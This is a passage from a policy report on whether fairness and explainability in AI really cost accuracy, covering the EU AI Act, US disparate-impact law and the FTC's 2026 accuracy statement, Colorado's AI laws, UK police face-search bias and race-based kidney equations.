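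Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite some evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but mostly in footnotes. One footnote mentions a Canadian report's view that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones. Another describes research that constrained a model during training to improve both its credit predictions and its interpretability. They cite Rudin only for the point that explanations added to a model can be wrong, not for her argument that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. They cite *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* only for the idea that people can follow about seven rules at once.

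The paper proposes letting a bank use a model that doesn't fully meet explainability standards if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler, more traditional models. The shortfall in explainability would have to be limited, and the bank would need safeguards such as frequent testing, human oversight and automatic shut-offs. If banks use such models to calculate capital, regulators could allow them only for certain types of loan or set a higher minimum for the resulting capital.

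The performance condition helps protect against false claims of a trade-off. The paper also suggests that developers justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler "challenger" models in a variety of scenarios, but the result depends on which challengers they choose. Suppose a bank's neural network has an AUC of 0.80 and its old logistic regression has 0.74. The bank could use this difference to argue for an exception, even though an explainable boosting machine it never tried might also reach 0.80. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't specify how good the challengers must be, or when a bank should repeat the comparison after receiving an exception.

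### The texts compared

| Text | How it describes trade-offs | Evidence cited | Allows for change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, risk framework, 2023 | Usual in general; possible for named pairs | None | Not explicitly |
| NIST, attack taxonomy, 2025 | Some stated flatly; others likely or possible | Research papers | Partly: calls their full description an open problem |
| TR 24028, 2020 | Possible for bias; a separate one within explanations | Papers on explanations only | No |
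| TR 24027, 2021 | Often needed for fairness; some impossible to design away | None for this passage | No |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Possible, but "inevitable" when tensions lead to them | None | Partly: asks for continual review |
| ICO, 2019 and 2020 | Often false for explainability; real for some other pairs | Not compared here | Yes: mentions emerging techniques |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, 2025 | Frequent for performance and explainability | An EBA consultation report | Partly: expects better explanation techniques |

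None of these texts treats trade-offs in general as fixed. The more common fault is that they don't separate the fundamental from the contingent.

Hedges can also disappear when people repeat a claim, as Vassilev's slides show. A company that quotes only "inevitable" from the EU guidelines, or "cannot be reconciled" from TR 24027, could make that text seem to support a much stronger claim than it does.

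### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is binding law, so its wording matters more. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as scoring people's creditworthiness or screening job applicants. The provider is the company that develops such a system, or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Providers must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

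The Act sets no minimum score for any of these properties and names no fairness metric, so providers have to interpret several flexible phrases. The impossibility theorems for fairness don't make the Act impossible to obey, because it doesn't require equal predictive value and equal error rates together.

| Provision | What it requires | How an unavoidable trade-off could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(3) | Manage risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce | A risk that none of them can reduce falls outside the duty |
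| Article 9(4) | Consider how the requirements interact and find an "appropriate balance" | The provider may accept less of one property to get enough of another |
| Article 9(5) | Eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible" | The provider may leave the remaining risk if it is acceptable, and use other controls |
| Article 15(1) | Achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | A lower level may count as appropriate |

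Recital 74 adds that the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity should reflect the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Recitals explain a law's aims and help courts interpret it, but don't create duties by themselves. Article 8, which is binding, also requires providers to take the state of the art into account when meeting all the requirements.

### How a claimed trade-off can decide a case

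Suppose the lender from the first section built its own credit-scoring system and has only model A (90% accurate, with a 10-point gap in error rates between two groups) and model B (86% accurate, with a 2-point gap). Unequal errors can put people's fundamental rights at risk, so the lender must reduce the gap as far as technically feasible. It argues that it can't narrow the gap without losing four points of accuracy, and that 86% would not be an appropriate level. A regulator who accepts this might let the lender keep model A and add a control, such as having staff review refused applications.

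Then another team builds model C, which is 91% accurate with a 3-point gap. If the lender can build a similar model, a 3-point gap is technically feasible with no loss of accuracy, and the lender's argument for keeping model A fails. Its obligations would then change even though the law had not. A regulator who didn't know about model C might keep accepting the old argument for years.

The law would still not settle the choice between B and C, which is a question of "appropriate balance" on which reasonable regulators could disagree.

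The Act also leaves unclear how soon model C would count, since it doesn't define "technically feasible" or "state of the art". When the Commission asked for technical standards in 2023, it described the state of the art as technical capability based on consolidated findings and accepted as good practice. That need not include research that is still experimental, so one new paper would not immediately change a provider's duties. But a method can be technically feasible before it becomes accepted practice, so a regulator might expect a provider to try it sooner. No court has ruled on the question because these duties don't apply yet.

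A claim that a trade-off is unavoidable therefore has legal value, even if the provider never calls it "fundamental", because it supports the argument that the provider has already done all that is feasible. That argument may be sound if a theorem proves the trade-off under assumptions that fit the case. But if the only evidence is that the provider's own attempts failed, the regulator needs to know what those attempts were.

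### The duty to document trade-offs

Under Annex IV, point 2(b) of the Act, technical documentation must describe "the decisions about any possible trade-off" in the technical solutions the provider adopted to meet the Act's requirements. The provider must prepare this documentation before selling or using the system and keep it up to date.

The duty covers the decision but doesn't expressly require the provider to say which alternatives it tried. The lender could write: "We accepted a 10-point gap because narrowing it to 2 points reduced accuracy by 4 points." That appears to satisfy the wording of point 2(b), but it doesn't show whether the lender tested two models or 200, looked for better data, or knew of model C.

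A regulator who wants to know more could use other requirements in the Act. The same point requires the rationale for key design choices, and other points require test reports and an explanation of why the performance metrics are suitable. Under Recital 65, providers should also document and explain their choice of measures to reduce risk. A regulator could reasonably argue that no rationale is complete without the alternatives, but a provider could reply that the Act mentions trade-offs specifically and asks only for the decisions.

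Providers give their documentation to authorities that request it, not to the public, so a researcher who had built model C would not know that a lender was claiming such a model couldn't exist. Providers of credit-scoring systems also assess their own compliance, and no independent body checks the systems before they are used. National financial supervisors will normally enforce the Act against the banks they already regulate, so their views on explainability will matter more in practice.

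The duty also leaves out some of the trade-offs that researchers have studied most, because it covers only the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Privacy falls mainly under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation, so a choice between privacy and accuracy may not need an entry. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate documentation requirements in Annex XI. This annex requires developers to document key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise, but doesn't mention trade-offs. It therefore doesn't require a developer to record, as a trade-off, how many harmless requests its model refuses in order to avoid harmful answers.

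### Application dates and European standards

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the rules apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so an old decision about a trade-off may escape review for some time.

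The supporting standards were late, which is one reason for the delay. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's general requirements into technical detail, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. The first draft standard, prEN 18286 on quality management, opened for public comment the same month. Separate standards are to cover risk management, bias, data quality, cybersecurity, and accuracy and robustness.

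These standards will be voluntary, but once the Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system built to it meets the requirements it covers. A standard on accuracy or bias could settle much of what Annex IV leaves open, for example by requiring providers to compare several methods before they accept a trade-off. If it only required them to write down their decision, the lender's one-sentence explanation might be enough. Providers with no listed standard to follow must argue directly from words such as "appropriate" and "technically feasible".

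## How has US law used the claim that fairness costs accuracy?

US discrimination law sometimes lets a company keep a model that disadvantages a protected group if the model serves a legitimate need and no fairer model would serve that need equally well. A claim that fairness reduces accuracy can therefore decide a lawsuit, and whether it is true depends on which models are possible in that case. Since 2025, the federal government has used, with little evidence, a much broader version of this claim to attack state laws on AI bias. Some of the government's opponents have replied, just as broadly, that removing bias makes models more accurate.

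### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

A neutral practice has a disparate impact if it falls more heavily on a protected group, such as people of one race or sex. The challenger doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of claim in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high-school diploma and certain test scores without showing that either predicted who would do the job well. Congress wrote the rule into employment law in 1991, and courts and agencies have applied similar rules to housing and lending. A case has three steps:

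1. The challenger shows a disparity and the practice that causes it.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate need.
3. The challenger can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 42% from another. The second rate is 70% of the first, and US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law have traditionally treated a ratio below 80% as a sign of disparate impact. The lender replies that it has to predict who will repay and that its model does so accurately. This justification is the second step of a disparate-impact case, and most machine-learning models pass it easily because developers choose them for their accuracy.

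The dispute is then about whether another model predicts repayment as well with a smaller gap. If none does, the lender can keep its current model. The lender can lose the case if such a model exists, even though its own model and the disparity are the same either way.

It is less clear how good the alternative has to be. The test in the official commentary to Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long been whether the lender's need can "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact. A lender would read "as well" to mean at least as accurately, while a challenger would stress "reasonably" and argue that a trivial loss of accuracy shouldn't count.

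### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Many different models can be about equally accurate on the same task, which researchers call model multiplicity. Two such models can make mistakes about different people, so their disparities can differ a great deal. In the following example, two groups each have 1,000 loan applicants. In group 1, 600 would repay the loan, and in group 2, 500 would.

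| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: good applicants refused | 40 | 70 |
| Group 1: bad applicants approved | 40 | 30 |
| Group 1: approval rate | 60% | 56% |
| Group 2: good applicants refused | 100 | 60 |
| Group 2: bad applicants approved | 20 | 40 |
| Group 2: approval rate | 42% | 48% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Both models make 200 mistakes about 2,000 people. Replacing X with Y narrows the gap in approval rates from 18 points to 8 and raises their ratio from 70% to 86%. A lender that had trained only model X could sincerely believe that 90% accuracy required the larger gap.

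The theorem on equal approval rates doesn't rule this out. Equal approval rates would force the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 10% under Zhao and Gordon's bound, given these base rates. With either model, the groups' error rates already add up to 20%, so the lender is far from the point where equal approval rates would require it to give up accuracy.

Multiplicity arises because developers make many choices that barely affect overall accuracy, such as which inputs to include, which training settings to use and which random numbers to start from. A developer who stops at the first good model accepts whatever disparity that model happens to have.

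Emily Black and her co-authors argued in 2024 that companies using algorithms for lending, housing and hiring should therefore have a duty to search for a less discriminatory model before they deploy one, and to use it if they find it. One reason they give is that a rejected applicant has no access to the lender's data or code, and so can rarely prove the third step. The lender already trains and compares many models, and can measure disparities at the same time with little extra work. They also appeal to the purpose of the doctrine, which excuses a disparity only when the business needs it. A business doesn't need a disparity it could have avoided by picking an equally good model.

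This is an argument about how courts and agencies should read the law. Under the traditional steps, the challenger has to identify the alternative. Multiplicity also doesn't guarantee that a search will succeed. If the data contain little information about one group, every accurate model may treat that group badly. And a company that tries a thousand models will find some that look fairer on the test data only by chance, so it has to check the one it chooses on new data.

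### The Upstart monitorship

The best-known attempt to apply these ideas to a working lending model involved Upstart, whose models help banks decide on personal loans. *Educational Redlining*, a February 2020 report by the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared loan offers for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, cites the report as an example of how poorly tested models can make credit more expensive in a discriminatory way.

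In December 2020, Upstart agreed out of court with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, that the law firm Relman Colfax would act as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at substantially lower rates, then looked for alternative models with a smaller disparity. It found candidates, but it and Upstart could not agree on how accurate a model had to be to count as an alternative.

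Part of the dispute was about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up. A small loss of accuracy can cost a large lender a significant amount of money through more defaults or fewer good loans. But if the law accepted even a tiny loss as a defence, a lender could reject nearly every alternative by measuring accuracy to enough decimal places.

The other part was about how precisely anyone could measure the loss. Suppose a lender tests two models on 2,000 past loans. The fairer model makes ten more mistakes, a loss of half a percentage point, and one model is right and the other wrong on 200 of the loans. The 95% margin of error on the difference is then about 1.4 points, so the fairer model could be anywhere from 1.9 points less accurate to 0.9 points more accurate.

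The monitor wanted the comparison to take this uncertainty into account, and Upstart did not accept its standard. If an alternative has to score at least as high as the current model, about half of all truly equal alternatives will fail by chance. If any alternative within the margin of error counts as equal, a worse alternative can pass more easily when the test sample is small, because the margin is wider. With 200,000 loans and the same rate of disagreement, the margin would shrink to about 0.14 points and a half-point loss would clearly be real, but the parties would still have to decide whether a loss of that size mattered.

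The monitorship ended in March 2024 with this question open. Since the arrangement was voluntary, no judge ruled on it.

### Federal lending rules

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority in enforcement. In July the regulator of national banks told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed deleting the passages that recognise such claims, arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise them.

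Without those passages, federal supervisors have little basis in Regulation B for asking a lender whether a fairer model would have worked as well. The question can still come up under other laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. An agency can't overrule that decision by changing its own regulations. The National Consumer Law Center points out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also encourages lenders to test their own systems for compliance.

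States can act too. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a settlement with the student loan company Earnest over AI that the state considered discriminatory (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). Earnest paid $2.5 million. Among other things, the state had objected to Earnest's use of the average default rate at an applicant's college, an objection similar to the complaint about Upstart.

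### Colorado's 2024 law and two presidential orders

In May 2024 the Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the first broad state law on AI discrimination. It covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as whether to hire or lend to them. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), developers of these systems and the companies using them had a duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". Companies using them also had to carry out impact assessments.

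Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination never took effect, but it became the White House's main example of a rule that makes AI less truthful. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which barred federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". In December 2025, he extended the argument to state law in Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that Colorado's ban "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

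The order cites no evidence for this. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *§ 6-1-1701. Definitions* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", but the order's quotation omits "unlawful", which makes it look as if the law banned all disparities. Under the three steps above, a disparity is generally lawful if it serves a legitimate need and no suitable alternative exists. On that reading, a lender whose most accurate model really was the only adequate one would not have been discriminating, so it would not have had to use a worse one. No court interpreted the definition before Colorado repealed it, so a stricter reading was possible.

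The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

### The FTC's theory of suppressed accuracy

The FTC missed that deadline by almost four months. Its two commissioners voted on July 1, 2026 to propose the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which appeared in the Federal Register on July 7 (91 Fed. Reg. 41638). The statement relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans practices likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices.

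The FTC argues that AI companies have represented in their advertising, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". On this argument, consumers expect a system to pursue their own goals, so a company that secretly steers it towards another goal may be deceiving them. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to produce "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question" to correct what the developer sees as historical injustices.

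The FTC then applies this to state law. It writes that a company's steering of its AI system may be deceptive even if it is "done in an effort to comply with state laws" such as Colorado's (*Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026, reprinted by Compliance Alliance). When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) explained that it regards a state law as "impliedly preempted", or overridden by federal law, "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

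A company can avoid the problem by telling users what its system is designed to achieve. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a sentence deep in the terms of service would not be enough.

The FTC also makes an exception for hallucinations, which it says do not "in and of themselves raise issues under Section 5" because they result "from technological and resource limitations that AI systems necessarily reflect". A company may still face FTC action for misleading people about how often its system hallucinates. The FTC also exempts limits that a developer imposes for cybersecurity and refusals to produce legally unprotected content.

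The evidence in the FTC's proposed policy statement is thin. Sayyed (2026) notes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that the claim about developers distorting facts rests on one news report about an employee's remarks. To show that consumers trust AI, the FTC cites a press article on an Anthropic study in which about 91% of users did not fact-check answers from the company's model. The National Consumer Law Center replies that only 11 of the 24 behaviours identified in the study as good practice could be observed, and that users may have checked answers outside the conversation. The Center also cites a 2026 poll in which 76% of Americans said they could trust AI hardly ever or only some of the time.

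### Who disputes the loss of accuracy?

The attorney general of Massachusetts and 20 others, including Colorado's, replied in a joint letter of July 31 that the FTC assumes compliance with state law will cause a "loss of accuracy" but never explains why preventing discrimination would have that effect. They argue that models have no neutral output for such laws to distort, because developers already shape them through the choice of training data, fine-tuning and human feedback. A hiring tool that rejects qualified older applicants, for example, is both discriminatory and bad at finding qualified people. The attorneys general conclude that changing models to obey the law does not make the models less accurate.

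The National Consumer Law Center goes further and claims that testing and debiasing make systems "more accurate, not less". It points out that bias can enter a model through unrepresentative data, biased labels or a badly chosen target. It fears that the FTC's statement would discourage companies from looking for these faults, and so make systems less accurate.

Other critics doubt that "accuracy" has a clear enough meaning for the FTC to enforce. Sayyed accepts it as a benchmark for factual questions but not for marriage advice or persuasive essays, where many different answers may be good. He would limit the policy to checkable claims, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to. The law firm ZwillGen also argues, in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), that the FTC misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

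Two think tanks that dislike state AI laws also oppose the FTC's solution. One is the libertarian Cato Institute. In its *Public Comment re*, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) agree with the FTC that laws like Colorado's burden free speech, but they don't want a federal agency to decide what is true. They ask how the agency would tell a political agenda from an accidental model error. They mention Anthropic's Fable 5, which was re-released with filters that pass some risky questions to less capable models. These filters could look like deceptive steering because users who expected the best answer would not get it, although the FTC's cybersecurity exception might cover part of this.

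Purnell and Thierer make a similar distinction in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), published by the R Street Institute. They share the worry about 50 different sets of state rules and want Congress to replace them with a national one. They want the FTC to focus narrowly on state laws that obstruct interstate commerce and leave the content of AI outputs alone. Neither think tank offers evidence on whether fairness reduces accuracy, since their objections would apply either way.

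### Does obeying Colorado require deception?

Even if fairness did reduce accuracy, the FTC's conclusion about state law would not follow. Sayyed points out that deception is a mismatch between what a company says and what its product does. A company could therefore obey both governments by adjusting its model to comply with Colorado's law and telling its users that it has done so. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours uniform federal rules, agrees and says it knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

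Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, stresses that the FTC's legal analysis covers companies' claims about their models, not the models' output. A company may build a chatbot with any political slant, as long as it doesn't suggest that the chatbot lacks that slant. Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, also notes that the agency commits itself to little. It says that federal law overrides state law "to the extent" of a conflict, but doesn't find that any particular state law conflicts.

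The FTC could still make one argument, that Colorado's law obstructs the purpose of a federal one. Courts sometimes set aside state laws for this reason, even when a company could obey both laws. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC might say Colorado's law pushes developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. No court has ruled on that argument.

Model multiplicity further weakens the supposed conflict. If the lender in the example replaces model X with model Y, its approval gap falls by ten points and its accuracy stays at 90%, so it has no loss of accuracy to hide. The FTC's theory could matter if the fairer model were, say, three points less accurate and its developer still advertised it as the most accurate available, but the developer could fix that by correcting the advertisement.

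### Both general claims against the evidence

Each side is right about some cases, as the earlier sections on fairness showed. The White House's claim fits best where a rule requires equal selection rates, the recorded outcomes are sound and base rates differ between groups. But neither of Colorado's laws requires equal selection rates, and Rodolfa and colleagues reduced large disparities in recall without a noticeable loss of precision.

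The National Consumer Law Center's claim holds where the bias comes from missing or misleading data, as with property-tax assessments. But it is false as a general rule, because Zhao and Gordon's income model lost accuracy when they pushed it hardest towards equal selection rates. The attorneys general also overgeneralize when they say that no change made for legal reasons lowers accuracy. Their claim is easier to defend for a change that only stops a hiring tool from rejecting qualified people because of their age.

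| Claim | Where the evidence supports it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-discrimination rules force false results | Strictly equal selection rates, sound records and different base rates | Models of equal accuracy with smaller disparities; faulty data |
| Removing bias makes systems more accurate | Missing inputs, biased labels or a poor target | Strong pressure towards equal selection rates when records are sound |

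The federal argument also mixes two kinds of system. The FTC's main example is a chatbot that gives a deliberately distorted answer to a factual question, which is less accurate by definition. Colorado's laws concern decisions about loans, jobs and housing, where a model predicts something that hasn't happened yet. Making such a prediction fairer doesn't falsify a known fact. One model might give an applicant a 20% chance of defaulting, while another equally accurate model gives 15%. The FTC connects the two kinds of system by arguing that a developer may be liable for what its customers do with a general-purpose system, and may therefore alter the system's outputs for everyone. That could happen, but the FTC hasn't shown that it does.

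### Hallucinations as a technological limit

The FTC regards a loss of accuracy from fairness as a choice that a company has to answer for, but a loss from hallucination as something that AI systems "necessarily" have. The attorneys general object to this view of hallucination, warning that AI advances quickly and that hallucinations may "eventually be abatable outputs" that result from developers' design choices.

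The evidence suggests that this has already happened to a considerable extent. As described earlier, leading models differ greatly in how often they guess when they lack an answer, so developers partly control the rate. The theorems on hallucination don't support a blanket exemption either, because they allow for a model that declines to answer.

A narrower reading of the FTC's exception would avoid this problem: it could cover only the false answers that remain after a developer has made reasonable use of known methods. Suppose a developer rewards guesses, knowing that this will raise its model's benchmark scores but also produce more false answers, and then advertises the model as its most reliable. This looks very much like the hidden steering that the FTC wants to punish, since the developer has put its scores ahead of what users expect. The exception as written might protect the developer,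 even as methods for avoiding hallucinations improved.

Sayyed, by contrast, calls the distinction between deliberate steering and technological limits sensible and wants the FTC to keep it. It makes sense in principle, because a company doesn't deceive anyone merely by selling an imperfect product. But applying it requires finding out which errors a developer could have avoided, and the answer changes over time.

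### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado gave up its original law before any court tested the claim about false results. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the department accused Colorado of compelling developers to discriminate, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A federal court halted enforcement on April 27. Arnold & Porter note that the court did so because the state was likely to replace the law, and that it did not rule on the merits.

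The replacement, SB 26-189, became law in May and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with the impact assessments, risk policies and annual reviews. It confirms that the state's existing discrimination laws apply when companies use automated tools. Lenders won't have to assess their models for foreseeable discrimination in advance, so there will be less evidence about whether fairer models were available.

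The law's remaining requirements mostly concern information for the people affected. The law covers tools whose output has more than a trivial influence on an important decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A lender must tell applicants that it uses such a tool. If it turns someone down or offers much worse terms, it must describe the tool's role. The applicant can then have wrong personal data corrected, though not the score itself, and can ask for a human to review the decision. Correcting wrong data should, if anything, make decisions more accurate.

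The new law still makes developers and users liable for discrimination, in proportion to their share of the fault. A developer isn't liable if a customer uses its product in a way the developer didn't intend. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. But the FTC says the new version "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one, because the threat of liability may pressure developers to alter their outputs.

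Colorado was still writing the detailed rules in the autumn. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, that the October 6 draft gave companies too little time. The state had promised only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wanted at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations.

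The FTC's statement was still a proposal at the end of August 2026, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version since. Even a final statement would only describe how the FTC plans to apply the existing ban on deception. It would not cancel Colorado's law, which companies must follow from January unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

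## What did public bodies do when a better method arrived?

Public bodies responded at very different speeds. The US transplant network banned race-based kidney equations ten months after researchers published a replacement. UK police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their face-search algorithm was biased. The government has since bought one that made no errors on the same test, but forces still use the old one. In the 1970s, the US Congress acted before a better method was ready, setting pollution limits that no car on sale could meet.

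### UK police face search

When UK police have a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, they can compare it with about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the first test described below. An algorithm gives each custody photograph a similarity score and lists the best matches that score above a threshold. A trained operator checks the list, followed by an investigating officer.

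The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned a test of the algorithm, version 5.5 of a product from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, reports the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women. The database included the volunteer's own photograph in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where any match above the threshold was therefore false.

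| Threshold | True matches found, Black people | True matches found, white people | Searches with a false match, Black women | Searches with a false match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.80 | 99.2% | 98.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 96.8% | 96.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the algorithm produced a false match in almost 10% of searches for Black women who were not in the database, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false matches for every group, but it made the algorithm miss more true matches, and the miss rate was higher for Black people (13%) than for white people (9%) or Asian people (2%).

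A false match affects somebody in the database, usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the unknown person in the picture, whom the police may then investigate. The number of people affected in each group also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the searches had followed the pattern of recent arrests. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the people whom the algorithm wrongly put at the top of its list.

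Police chiefs heard about the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, then ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. Wilding and Boffey describe the decision and its reversal, based on the council's documents, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

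At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean about 3,500 searches with possible matches instead of 14,000. But it doesn't show how many criminals the police would have missed, because some of the lost matches were false. On the laboratory's images, a threshold of 0.70 produced a false match in about a third of searches for people who weren't in the database. To measure what the police would lose under the stricter threshold, the council would have needed to know how many of the lost matches were of the right person, and no published figure shows this.

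The trade-off was much milder in the laboratory. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced false matches from 2.7% to 0.2% of searches, while true matches fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%. One likely reason is that the volunteers' photographs were sharp and well framed, whereas a blurred image from a security camera can get a low score even when the match is correct.

Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office says the algorithm found more than 99% of true matches at the police's setting, which, on the test images, implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. In the parliamentary answer *Police*, the policing minister, Jones (2026), said that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, aiming to balance fairness between groups against the need to find true matches.

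The government eventually chose a different algorithm, from the company Idemia, through an open competition in which bidders' algorithms had to perform well in the government's own tests, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the second evaluation. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports the results of testing the new algorithm on the same volunteers. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's own scale, the algorithm found every true match and made no false ones. It therefore had no errors to distribute unequally, and the police could have had both properties on these images.

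Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a much stricter threshold of 7727, the algorithm found 97.4% of true matches for Asian people, 95.2% for white people and 92.5% for Black people. Poorer images could narrow the safe range or eliminate it. The sample was also small for some groups and included only 60 Black women. Even if none of 60 randomly chosen people triggers a false match, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

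A cheaper improvement may have been available earlier. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec had already reached version 5.9. The company told the publication that its upgrades since version 5.5 had significantly reduced bias, but the reported part of its statement gives no figures.

Outside pressure came late because the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, didn't know about the bias. Ministers learned of it in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* records. The regulator's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says it learned of the bias in late November 2025, shortly before the government published the results, and calls the delay disappointing.

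The Home Office first expected the new system to come into use in 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on November 4, said that forces could begin to adopt the algorithm "from next year". It also described the algorithm as proven to be "without bias", which goes further than the laboratory's finding. Jones had been more accurate in March, saying that the algorithm "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias".

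The government now plans a law requiring independent bias tests for any such technology the police use, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using it. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the old algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, and that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead and not evidence (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026, summarising a Guardian article). Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they have questioned by mistake.

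### Kidney function and transplant waiting lists

Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. A widely used US equation from 2009 combined creatinine with age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher measured GFRs on average at the same creatinine level.

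The race multiplier made the 2009 equation more accurate for Black patients as a group. Inker and colleagues tested the equation on 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured directly, and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 2021. With the multiplier, the equation overestimated Black patients' GFR by a median of 3.7 units. Deleting the multiplier and changing nothing else made it underestimate their GFR by 7.1.

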